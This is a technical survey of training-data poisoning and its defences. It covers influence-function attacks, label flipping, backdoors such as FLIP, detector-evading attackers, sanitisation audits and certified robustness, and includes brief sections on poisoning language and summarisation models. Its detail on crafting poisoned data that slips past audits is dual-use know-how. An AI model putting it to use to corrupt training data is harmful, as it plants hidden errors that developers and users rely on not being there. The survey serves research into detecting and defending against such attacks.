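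Koh and Liang attacked 591 test images separately, using a different altered training set for each. Altering one training image reversed the prediction on 335 test images (57%), altering two reversed 77%, and altering ten reversed all but one. When they attacked 30 photographs of one dog together, altering a single training image reversed 16 of the predictions.

Such small changes worked because the frozen layers magnified them. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about the full average distance when measured in the network's features. A defender who inspected the features might therefore notice changes that a person looking at the pictures would miss. The attack also pushed images in directions where the training set varies little, so few other examples constrain the parameters.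 Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows.

Ambiguous training images were the most effective ones to alter. To attack the 30 dog photographs, Koh and Liang altered an image that showed both a dog and a fish. The model gave this image's label a probability of 77%, the lowest for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. In logistic regression, the probability that the model gives the wrong label multiplies the effect of a small change to the image. That probability is 0.23 for the image of the dog and the fish, but only 0.001 for an image whose label the model gives a probability of 99.9%.

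An attacker who flips labels has no comparable reason to prefer ambiguous images, because a flip changes an example's effect on the model by the same amount no matter how confident the model was.

### An earlier attack that began with a wrong label

Koh and Liang describe their method as mathematically equivalent to an earlier attack on SVMs. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) added one point to the training set, fixed its label, and moved its input step by step to raise the SVM's hinge loss on a separate validation set. They found the best direction by differentiating the conditions that a trained SVM must satisfy. Koh and Liang differentiate the corresponding condition for a smooth loss, which is that its gradient is zero at the minimum. Both methods give the same result for continuous changes to the inputs.

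The SVM derivation holds only while every training point stays in the same category (beyond the margin, exactly on it, or inside it). Biggio and colleagues therefore took small steps and updated the SVM after each one.

The attack began with a copy of a random digit, given the wrong label. In example runs with 100 training images of two digits, the test error was 2–5% with the mislabelled copy included. Changing the copy's pixels raised the error to 15–20%, so most of the damage came from altering the input. The changes were easy to see, with the foot of a 7 straightening until the digit resembled a 1. Results also varied considerably between random training sets.

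### Flipping labels to change one prediction

Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the method to labels to find out how easily an attacker could change the predictions of an undefended classifier. They used the dog and fish images again, retraining only the last layer of a pre-trained Inception network. For a given test image, they ranked the training examples by influence on its loss, flipped the label of the top-ranked example, recalculated the influences and repeated the process. After each flip, they also checked the other test images. If flips aimed at one image reversed the prediction on another, and there were fewer of them than in the best attack found so far on that second image, they recorded them as its new best attack.

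They ran a similar attack on handwritten 1s and 7s, along with a simpler one that flips the labels of the training images closest to the test image in feature space. For each test image they kept whichever attack needed fewer flips, so the digit results cannot show how much the influence estimates contributed.

| Flips allowed per test image | Accuracy on dogs and fish (1,800 training images) | Accuracy on 1s and 7s (13,007 training images) |
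|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 29.3% | 98.2% |
| 25 | 0.5% | – |
| 100 | 0% | 91.6% |
| 500 | – | 46.7% |
| 1,000 | – | 15.0% |
| 2,000 | – | 0.7% |

These accuracies apply to an attacker who may choose a new set of flips for every test image. They do not mean that one set of 25 wrong labels would make the classifier fail on nearly all dogs and fish.

The size of the training set explains only part of the contrast between the columns. Flipping ten of the dog and fish labels (0.6%) reduced accuracy to 29%, whereas flipping 100 of the digit labels (0.8%) reduced it only to 92%. Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that more complex data sets and classifiers are generally more susceptible.

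In the two attacks on dogs and fish, flipping labels was also much weaker than altering images. Accuracy across all test images was 43% after Koh and Liang altered one training image, compared with 94% after one label flip. With ten changes, the figures were 0.2% and 29%. A flip can only reverse the effect of a feature vector already in the training set, whereas an attacker who alters the image can move the vector to where it does the most harm. The comparison is rough because Koh and Liang also searched more extensively, using up to 100 rounds of retraining for each test image.

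Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks "quite rudimentary" and expect that others could improve on them. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper bounds on the classifier's robustness. If the attack needed 400 flips to change a prediction, a better one might need 200. A lower bound requires a proof, which their certified defence provides.

### Why the effects of many changes do not simply add

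The influence estimate for a group of changes is the sum of the estimates for its members. If that were exact, an attacker could find the best group by sorting. Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction for the case where someone removes a group of training examples. Let p be the group's share of the data, H_U the average Hessian over the group, and Δ₁ the first-order estimate of the parameter change. The correction to the parameters is

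p/(1 − p) · (I − H⁻¹H_U)Δ₁,

where I is the identity matrix. If the group's curvature is typical of the data, H⁻¹H_U is close to the identity and the correction is close to zero. If the group is large and unusual, the correction can be large. For a single example it is negligible, because it shrinks with the square of the size of the training set.

In tests with logistic regression, the corrected estimates correlated more strongly with the results of retraining. On handwritten digits, the correlation almost always improved by over 40% when Basu and colleagues removed more than 36% of the data at random. When they removed examples of a single class, it improved by at least 15% at every group size.

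The correction contains a term for every pair of examples, so sorting by individual influence no longer finds the best group. Basu and colleagues instead optimised over whole groups, and on artificial data this found groups with higher influence, especially when the groups were large. However, they measured influence with their own second-order formula rather than by retraining, which favours their method in the comparison.

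This problem is smaller for label flips, at least in logistic regression. Flips leave the Hessian at any given parameters unchanged, so this correction is zero, leaving only a smaller interaction that arises as the parameters move. In the logistic example with four points, flipping one outer label lowered the slope by 0.49, and flipping both lowered it by 0.93, slightly less than twice as much. Recalculating the influences after each flip, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did, accounts for this movement. It can still miss labels that do little harm individually but a lot together. This risk is greater in an SVM, where one flip can push other points across the margin.

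Basu and colleagues tested both versions of the estimate on a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits. Both underestimated the effect of removing groups of training examples, and neither correlated significantly with the effect measured by retraining.

### Fragile estimates in deep networks

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network had suggested that influence functions still work when their assumptions don't hold. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the test on larger networks. They chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a middling loss. For each, they removed the 40 most influential training images, one at a time, and continued training from the existing parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss, which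 is 1 if the two orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

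Each entry is based on one test image and 40 training images, so small differences mean little, but the decline from the smallest network to the largest is clear. Basu and colleagues attribute part of the decline to depth, since deeper networks had more sharply curved losses. On a small data set of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. In another network on the same data, training without weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) lowered it from 0.97 to 0.51. But weight decay did not always help. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for the image with the highest loss was higher without it, at 0.73.

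For the small convolutional network, the estimates were good for the most influential training images but much worse for images at the 30th percentile of influence. This matters particularly for label flipping because the less influential images tend to be those that a model fits confidently, and an attacker may want to flip their labels.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. These low correlations are weaker evidence against influence functions than they seem, because retraining is a poor test here. Two more rounds of training on the full data set changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.68, and changes of that size would hide the effect of removing a single image.

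Bae and colleagues, in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes. Two are errors in the ordinary sense: the straight-line approximation, and the approximate inversion of the Hessian. These turned out to be small. The other three are differences between what influence functions estimate and what retraining does:

- Retraining from random parameters can reach a different solution from the one that training reached before.
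- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.
- If the first training run stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

Bae and colleagues then defined a quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes the network obtained by raising the loss on the removed example while keeping the parameters, and the outputs on the training data, close to their original values. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, the influence estimates had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with continued training and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the same three correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81.

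These correlations with retraining are even lower than those Basu and colleagues found, probably because Bae and colleagues removed training images at random. Removing a single image usually has almost no effect, so chance differences between training runs are easily larger than the effect being measured.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not fragile, and that the PBRF can stand in for retraining in many applications, including poisoning attacks. The first conclusion is reasonable for finding suspicious training examples. The claim about poisoning is much less convincing, because an attack succeeds only if the victim's actual training run produces the wrong prediction. The attacks on the dog-versus-fish classifier avoided this problem because the victim retrained only the last layer.

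### Exact gradients and their conditions

Researchers can avoid the Hessian by differentiating the training run itself. They had done this for years, for example to tune learning rates, but the computation was very difficult and became practical for large models only in 2025. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) treats training as a function that takes the weight on each training example and returns the finished model's behaviour. The gradient of this function, called a metagradient, shows how a slight change in each weight would alter that behaviour. The paper computes metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters and uses them, among other things, to poison training data so that overall accuracy falls.

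The computation works backwards through every training step. The obvious method, storing a copy of the model after each step, takes far too much memory. *GUILD* (2026), which uses metagradients to choose training data for robots, reports that a procedure called REPLAY reduces memory use to a practical level and still gives exact results. *MAGIC* (2025) applies the idea to data attribution, the task of predicting how a model's behaviour depends on its training data.

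*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes predictions of the loss on a given test example as near-perfect. It addresses the remaining problem, which is that the compute required grows with the number of test predictions. This would matter little to an attacker who cares about only one prediction.

Randomness is a more serious obstacle for an outsider. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that exact scores describe one particular run, with the initial parameters and the order of training examples fixed. The outcome then depends only on the data, and anyone who controls the run can check the scores by retraining. Older methods try to predict the average outcome over fresh runs, where part of the variation has nothing to do with the data. Someone who submits wrong labels to a company does not know how the company will initialise its model or shuffle its data. The exact scores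 also depend on a training recipe smooth enough for the gradient to be informative. Exact gradients therefore help a developer investigating a finished model more than an outsider trying to corrupt a future one.

Influence estimates are usually tested on random subsets of the training data. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes training a model on each of 100 such subsets and comparing the predicted ranking of the results with the actual one. A method can do well on this test and still be wrong about the most harmful set of flips, because an attacker searches for the largest predicted effect, and that search favours sets whose effect the method overestimates.

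Estimates that rely on the Hessian remain doubtful in large language models. *Under the Influence* (2026) lists theoretical reasons for them to fail, including violated assumptions, sensitivity to randomness in retraining, and a tendency to miss group effects. Some researchers have instead changed what the estimates are meant to match. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* adopted the PBRF as its target, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges group estimates against the PBRF rather than against retraining on the original objective.

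The most direct evidence about attacks comes from Infusion, a 2026 method that uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples for targeted poisoning. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), Infusion changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects on transformers and language models faded with longer training.

### Some test images are much harder to attack

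Even a strong attack with full knowledge of the victim does not work equally well on every target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, examined clean-label attacks on image classifiers. Their main test used gradient matching, which alters training images so that training on them pushes the parameters in the direction of the attacker's chosen error. The attacker could alter 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the attack counted as a success only if the network gave the test image one particular wrong class.

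Xu and colleagues attacked 100 pictures of planes, aiming at each of the nine other classes in turn, and trained eight networks for every attack. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

They then looked for a way to predict the difference without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs each and recorded how often each test image was classified correctly across all epochs. Attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 planes that were most consistently classified correctly, and 93.8% of the time on the 50 least consistent. The 93.8% may be inflated, because clean networks already misclassify some of those images. In a later analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and target class because the clean model already predicted the attacker's class.

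For pictures of dogs, attacks that altered 1% of the training images succeeded 96% of the time on the most consistent images and 99% on the least consistent. The gap was wider when attacks altered only 0.1% of the training images, with success rates of 26% and 66%.

Consistency predicts an attack's success better for the most and least consistent images than for ordinary ones. Among 200 randomly chosen test images from one class, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, but −0.51 for another attack, Bullseye Polytope. The tendency for less consistent images to be easier to attack did not hold on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. In one test there, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts against the most consistent images and 25% against the least consistent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which makes the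 record of predictions during training too noisy to be useful.

None of these attacks flipped labels, but the number of flips needed to change a prediction, which Rosenfeld and colleagues counted, varies just as widely from one test image to another. On the handwritten digits, 100 flips were enough to make the classifier wrong on about 8% of test images, while 15% were still classified correctly after 1,000. In a linear model, a flip's effect on a test image's score does not depend on how far that score is from zero, so images with scores near zero generally need fewer flips.

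## Finding flipped labels and training in spite of them

A defender can look for flipped labels before the final training run, or train in a way that limits the damage they do. The first approach, called sanitisation, removes or relabels suspicious examples. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a flip leaves no odd artefact in the input, so the defender can rely only on the mismatch between input and label. How easy that mismatch is to spot depends on what the defender compares the label with. A model trained on the flipped labels is a poor choice because it has learned to predict many of them.

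### Self-influence and human inspection

Koh and Liang used influence to decide which training labels a person should check first. They rank each example by its self-influence, the estimated rise in the loss on that example if training had left it out. A high score means that the model fits the label largely because the example itself was in the training set. In logistic regression the estimated rise is

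(1/n)·p²·xᵀH⁻¹x,

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to the opposite label. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x is large for unusual inputs, about which the other examples tell the model little. Ranking by training loss takes only p into account.

Koh and Liang tested this with a logistic regression model that used word counts, trained on 4,147 emails from Enron1, a collection of spam and legitimate mail. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and simulated an inspector who checks emails in ranked order and corrects every flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, ranking by self-influence, which needed no clean test data, did better than ranking by loss or checking at random.

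Flipped labels are easier to find when they are random, as the four training points at −2, −1, 1 and 2 show. If an attacker flips one outer label, the least-squares slope falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The flipped label then has a squared loss of 1.96, while the others have at most 0.64, so ranking by loss or by self-influence puts it first. If the attacker flips both outer labels, the slope becomes −0.2. The flipped labels now have a loss of only 0.36 each, compared with 1.44 for each of the correct inner labels, so an inspector who ranks by loss would check both correct labels before either wrong one. Self-influence gives all four points the same score, because the outer points' unusual inputs offset their low loss, so ranking by it is better than ranking by loss but no better than checking at random.

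### Influence and content checks for summaries

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies influence functions to language models that summarise documents. In its tests, attackers corrupt the summaries but not the documents, for example by pairing a positive document with a negative summary. This is the closest counterpart to a label flip in text generation, although a summary can be wrong in many more ways than a class label.

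The defender first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and estimates how much each document–summary pair affects the loss on 1,000 clean documents. For the 20% of pairs with the largest influence, separate programs check whether the summary reverses the document's sentiment, contains toxic language, contradicts the document's facts or portrays demographic groups unequally. The defender treats a pair that fails any check as poisoned, then trains the model a little further to raise its loss on the poisoned pairs and undo what it learned from them.

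With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the top 20% by influence contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Most of the pairs in that group were still clean, so the method relies heavily on the content checks. Thota and Nilizadeh designed these checks for the four kinds of corruption they introduced, so an attack with another aim might pass them all.

The paper reports a recall of 84 to 94% for the full method, and defines recall as the share of poisoned pairs that the method identifies. These figures probably refer only to the poisoned pairs that reached the content checks. They can't refer to all the poisoned pairs, because each figure is higher than the share that reached the checks. For the sentiment attack on the BART-Large model, 86% of the poisoned pairs reached the checks and the reported recall was 93%, so on this reading the method found about 80% of all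 the poisoned pairs.

When Thota and Nilizadeh also tested an attacker who spreads the poisoned pairs evenly over high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Under such adaptive attacks, the defence recovers 78 to 82% of the model's original behaviour according to the paper's introduction, but about 89 to 91% according to its results. The paper also suggests that a defender without clean data could treat low-influence examples as clean, but this would be unsafe against an attacker who puts a third of the poisoned pairs among them.

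Retraining from scratch is sometimes better than using extra training to undo the damage. On average, retraining without the detected pairs took 18 minutes and removed all of the attack's effects, while the extra training took 14 minutes and removed 85% of them. The extra training is easier to justify for larger models, where retraining takes hours.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Computing influence requires a trained model, but a defender can also compare labels before training. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed a nearest-neighbour rule. For each training example, the defender finds the k other examples with the closest inputs and, if at least a fraction η of them have the most common label, gives the example that label. The idea is that the most damaging flips tend to lie far from the decision boundary,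 where a wrong label stands out among correct ones.

With two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbours always has at least half the votes. Paudice and colleagues set η to 0.5 in their main experiments, so the rule replaced every example's own label with the majority label of its neighbours before the classifier was trained.

They tested the rule against a greedy attack that tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that does the most harm on separate data. The three data sets covered breast tumours, handwritten 1s and 7s, and spam, with 100 training examples from each. Flipping 20 labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 for tumours, 6.0 for digits and 4.5 for spam. After relabelling, the error was close to its level before the attack on tumours and spam, and slightly above it on digits. Without an attack,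 relabelling raised the error slightly.

The rule is weakest where the classes overlap, because the neighbours of a correctly labelled example may belong to the other class. Paudice and colleagues expect these mistakes to affect both classes about equally and so do little harm. The defender also needs a small trusted data set to choose k, because the best k is larger when more labels are flipped. Flips that lie close together are a more serious problem, since with k = 10, six flipped neighbours are enough to make the rule change a correct label to a wrong one. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated flips and subtler attacks to future work.

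Later tests by Bal and colleagues gave mixed results. With 10% of labels flipped on handwritten 1s and 7s, relabelling raised an SVM's accuracy from 92.0% to 97.7%. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 70.6%. On artificial two-dimensional data with no flips, it lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1% with one choice of kernel settings.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022) that attackers can defeat common sanitisation methods by designing their poisoning with the defence in mind.

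### One neighbour test in three feature spaces

Paudice and colleagues measured distances between the inputs themselves, which label flips cannot alter. This works less well for photographs, because two pictures of the same thing can have very different pixels. Defenders therefore usually compare features from a network's last hidden layer, and that network has often been trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam measured how much the choice of features matters.

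The experiment used FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, to flip 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10. In this version, the backdoor makes the network classify dogs as cats when the picture contains the trigger. The defender has the images and their labels, but has no examples known to be clean and doesn't know which classes are under attack. The neighbour test gives each image a suspicion score equal to the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label.

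Dey and Islam measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
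| DINOv2, a public network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

All three cases used the same images, flipped labels and test. The last row is only a control, since a defender with the correct labels would not need to look for wrong ones. It shows that the network's features suit the task well unless the network has been fitted to flipped labels. Training on a dog labelled "cat" moves the dog's features towards those of the cats, where most of its neighbours are also labelled "cat".

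Ranking images by the poisoned network's loss detected flipped labels somewhat better than using its features did, with an AUROC of 0.757. But catching 90% of the flipped labels this way would mean deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, more than half of the data set. Ranking by loss fails against these chosen flips much as it does on the four points, because the trained model has fit the wrong labels.

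DINOv2 was trained without labels on a large collection of web images, which included the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10. Comparing each CIFAR-10 image with its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. Dey and Islam warn that medical scans, satellite pictures and industrial images, which they did not test, may not group by class in the same way.

The result also applies only to tests that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering, an older defence, splits the images in each class into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. Within the cat class, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned network's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method relies on a separate group that forms when a network is trained on the poisoned data, and DINOv2 was not trained on that data.

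### SPECTRE and the cost of deleting images

Activation clustering is one of several defences that look for unusual groups in a poisoned network's features. Another, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most. It scores each image by its distance from the class average in that direction, removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. This works when the poison accounts for much of the variation, but the natural variety of a class can hide the poison.

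SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced in 2021, is designed to prevent this. It estimates the natural variation with statistics that a minority of unusual images cannot easily distort, then rescales the features so that the remaining differences stand out. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a different kind of backdoor and found it unreliable, with failures on datasets including CIFAR-10.

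Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP. Two of them, Hayase and Oh, helped develop SPECTRE. Dey and Islam confirmed that SPECTRE works against the truck-to-deer backdoor and then examined how many images it deletes.

For comparison, Dey and Islam built a "prototype" audit on DINOv2's features. It averages the features of all images with a given label, drops the 20% of images furthest from that average, and recomputes the average from the rest. It treats an image as suspicious if the image is more similar to another class's average than to the average for its own label. After each defence, they retrained the network from scratch on the remaining images three times, with different random seeds.

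| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

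Even a network trained on correct labels, which is 92.6% accurate, mistakes 0.1% of trucks with the trigger for deer and 6.1% of dogs with the trigger for cats. The prototype audit therefore removed the truck backdoor completely and greatly weakened the dog backdoor. On two other class pairs, car to truck and cat to dog, the attack succeeded 24.6% and 24.4% of the time after the audit.

SPECTRE deletes 20% of every class because its scores are comparable only within a class, and the defender does not know which class contains the flips. The prototype audit deletes about 6% of the data. To find 90% of the flips in the truck attack, SPECTRE would delete 8,555 correctly labelled images and the prototype audit 69. Many of SPECTRE's mistaken deletions happen because the defender does not know which class to search. If the defender knew that the flips were among the images labelled "cat", SPECTRE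 would find 83% of them and delete 1,739 correctly labelled images. The prototype audit gives a similar result, finding 90% and deleting 2,082.

The prototype audit also takes less computing time than SPECTRE. Running DINOv2 over the images takes about 8% as long as training the network once. SPECTRE needs features from a network trained on the flipped labels, so the defender has to train twice.

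Trucks and deer are easy to tell apart, which helps to explain why the audit worked so well on them. Dey and Islam counted how many images in one class an attacker could relabel as another so that at least half of their neighbours would share the new label. No truck could pass as a deer in this way, but 72 cars could pass as trucks, 82 cats as dogs and 265 dogs as cats. About a quarter of the attack survived on each of these last three pairs, despite their different counts. The three are among the four hardest of CIFAR-10's 90 ordered pairs of classes by this measure, so the audit might do better on most others. The count was zero for 29 pairs, but Dey and Islam trained networks for only one of these, so the evidence for complete removal comes from a single pair.

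### Better detection can leave a stronger backdoor

Researchers usually compare detectors by scores such as AUROC, without retraining the network. Dey and Islam show that this can mislead a defender. They ran Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, on the same DINOv2 features. This method compares each label with the class probabilities predicted by a model that did not train on that example. For the dog backdoor, its AUROC was 0.959, slightly above the prototype audit's 0.951. But when both methods deleted the same number of images, attack success was 67.3% after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit.

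AUROC takes the whole ranking into account, including the thousands of correct labels that no method would flag, but deletion affects only the top of the ranking. A related measure, AUPRC, gives more weight to the top by averaging the share of flagged labels that are wrong. It ranked the two methods correctly, with 0.353 for Confident Learning and 0.727 for the prototype audit.

AUPRC doesn't reliably predict safety either. For the truck backdoor, Confident Learning and the neighbour test had similar AUPRCs (0.584 and 0.614), but attack success after retraining was 51.3% with Confident Learning and 8.6% with the neighbour test. Some flips evidently contribute more to the backdoor than others, and neither measure accounts for this. Dey and Islam also point to cases where a higher AUPRC went with a slightly worse model. Those cases are weaker evidence because the differences were only about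 three percentage points, little more than the variation between training runs.

In a further test, the attacker could see the defender's features and scoring program and chose only flips that would look unsuspicious. The prototype audit, the best method against an unprepared attacker, found just 1.4% of these flips in the dog attack, while the cruder neighbour test found 58.5% of them. The neighbour test was also harder to evade. With the same limit on suspicion, an attacker could place only 5 flips below its threshold, compared with 579 below the prototype audit's.

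However, avoiding detection made this attacker's backdoor much less effective. The attack succeeded 14% to 24% of the time after audits that deleted 5% of the data. Without any defence, its success rate was only four or five points higher, while the unrestricted attack reached 94.7%. An audit can therefore limit an attacker even when it finds few of the flips. The extent of this protection is uncertain, because the simulated attacker only selected from FLIP's existing suggestions and did not search for a new attack under the same restrictions.

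Finding more flips did not always reduce attack success much. Against the attacker trying to evade the prototype audit, one method found 45% of the flips and another found 28%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two points. Dey and Islam suggest relabelling the suspects or giving them less weight, but tested neither.

### Training against a simulated attacker

FLORAL, a defence by Bal and colleagues, trains an SVM while a simulated attacker keeps changing the labels, without first trying to find the wrong ones. In each round, the attacker takes a group of points with the largest dual weights and flips the labels of a random half of them. The SVM then adjusts its weights by one gradient step on the changed labels and moves them to the nearest values that satisfy its constraints. The attacker uses these new weights to choose the next flips.

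Bal and colleagues describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which the SVM moves first by setting its weights and the attacker responds by choosing labels. Their objectives differ, as the SVM minimises its training objective while the attacker targets the points with the most weight.

The simulated attacks stop the SVM from relying too heavily on any one label, because a point that gains a large weight becomes a likely target in the next round. If the data already contain wrong labels, the simulated attacker sometimes flips one back. On artificial data, FLORAL corrected 25 to 35% of the wrong labels, a figure that excludes the correct labels FLORAL made wrong.

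The artificial data form two crescents in a plane, and the attacker flips points far from a straight boundary. These are the final accuracies on correctly labelled test data, averaged over five runs with the same kernel settings:

| Labels flipped | Plain SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| 5% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 15% | 82.3% | 91.7% |
| 20% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
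| 25% | 71.7% | 76.8% |

FLORAL's advantage is large when 15% or 20% of the labels are flipped, and it loses almost no accuracy on clean data. Ordinary adversarial training, which prepares a neural network for small changes to the inputs, did not offer the same protection. Its final accuracy fell from 96.4% on clean data to 65.5% with a quarter of the labels flipped.

On film reviews, nearly all of FLORAL's improvement over the language model RoBERTa came from putting an SVM on top of RoBERTa's features. With 40% of 20,000 training labels flipped, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 77.2%. A plain SVM on RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, and FLORAL reached 86.4% on the same features, so the game added 0.6 percentage points.

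The description of the experiment also does not make clear whether RoBERTa was trained on correct or flipped labels before producing those features. If the labels were correct, the features correspond to the control in Dey and Islam's study, and a real defender would not have them.

On handwritten 1s and 7s with 25% of labels flipped, FLORAL finished training with 83.0% accuracy, compared with 74.1% for the plain SVM and 82.2% for Curie, a defence that clusters the data and discards suspicious points. Curie peaked higher during training, at 88.7% to FLORAL's 85.3%, but a defender would need clean data to know when to stop. This test may favour FLORAL, because the attack chose its flips by the same rule as FLORAL's simulated attacker. Bal and colleagues also report that FLORAL was more accurate than other defences under ALFA, the tilting attack and Paudice and colleagues' greedy attack.

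The defender must choose how many labels the simulated attacker may flip. A small number works best on clean data, and a larger number works better when many labels are already wrong. For the crescents, Bal and colleagues tried several values and reported the best. They also matched the settings of Curie and nearest-neighbour relabelling to the true share of flipped labels. A defender who does not know how many labels are wrong could not tune any of these methods as well.

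Bal and colleagues prove that FLORAL's training converges if the weights start close enough to an equilibrium and the steps are small. Near the equilibrium, the attacker keeps choosing the same labels, so the SVM is effectively training on a fixed data set. The proof assumes that the weights alone determine which labels the attacker flips, but the actual algorithm picks at random from the highest-weighted points. The proof also covers only convergence and gives no upper limit on how many test predictions a real attacker could change.

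## How randomised labels yield a guarantee against flips

Sanitisation and adversarial training can weaken known attacks, but neither limits what a new attack could do. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove such a limit for each prediction separately. Their method replaces a single classifier with a majority vote over classifiers trained on copies of the data, each with more wrong labels added at random.

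### Voting over noisy labels

The method is a form of randomised smoothing, which researchers first used to protect against altered inputs at prediction time. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adds random noise to many copies of an image and predicts the class that a network returns most often. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small deliberate change to the image cannot change the prediction. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a published result.

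Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed that the proof works for any function with two possible outputs. They apply it to a function φ that covers the whole process of training a classifier and then predicting one test input. The training inputs and the test input stay fixed, so φ takes a list of n labels and returns 0 or 1. (The method is easier to write with labels of 0 and 1 than with −1 and +1.)

The defender flips each label independently with probability q and considers how often φ returns each answer. The smoothed classifier predicts the more frequent answer, whose share of the vote is p. If an attacker has already flipped a few labels, the random flips still produce much the same distribution of noisy label lists, so the vote can change only a little.

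### From a vote share to a number of flips

Let Y be the list of labels the defender received, and let Y′ be a list that differs from Y in r places, such as the labels before an attack. Random flipping turns each list into a probability distribution over noisy lists. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, averaged under one of the distributions.

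Because the defender flips each label independently, the divergence is a sum over the labels, and the places where Y and Y′ agree add nothing. At a place where they differ, the noisy label matches Y with probability 1 − q if the defender started from Y, and with probability q if the defender started from Y′. Each such place adds

(1 − q) log((1 − q)/q) + q log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q),

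so the total divergence is r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q).

The other half of the argument is the divergence that an attacker needs to overturn the vote. The winning answer's share must fall from p to one half. Looking only at the vote, and not at the whole list of labels, discards information, and this can never increase the divergence. The two distributions must therefore be at least as far apart as a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability p. That divergence is

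½ log(½/p) + ½ log(½/(1 − p)) = −½ log(4p(1 − p)).

Rosenfeld and colleagues take this general condition from *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences*. Combining the two halves gives their certificate. No r flips can change the vote as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

Both logarithms are negative, so the ratio is positive. With q = 0.4 and p = 0.99, the numerator is log(0.0396) = −3.229 and the denominator is −0.162. The ratio is 19.9, so the guarantee covers up to 19 flips.

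| Smoothing noise q | Flips certified at p = 0.99 | Opposing vote share (1 − p) needed to certify 23 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19 | 0.6% |
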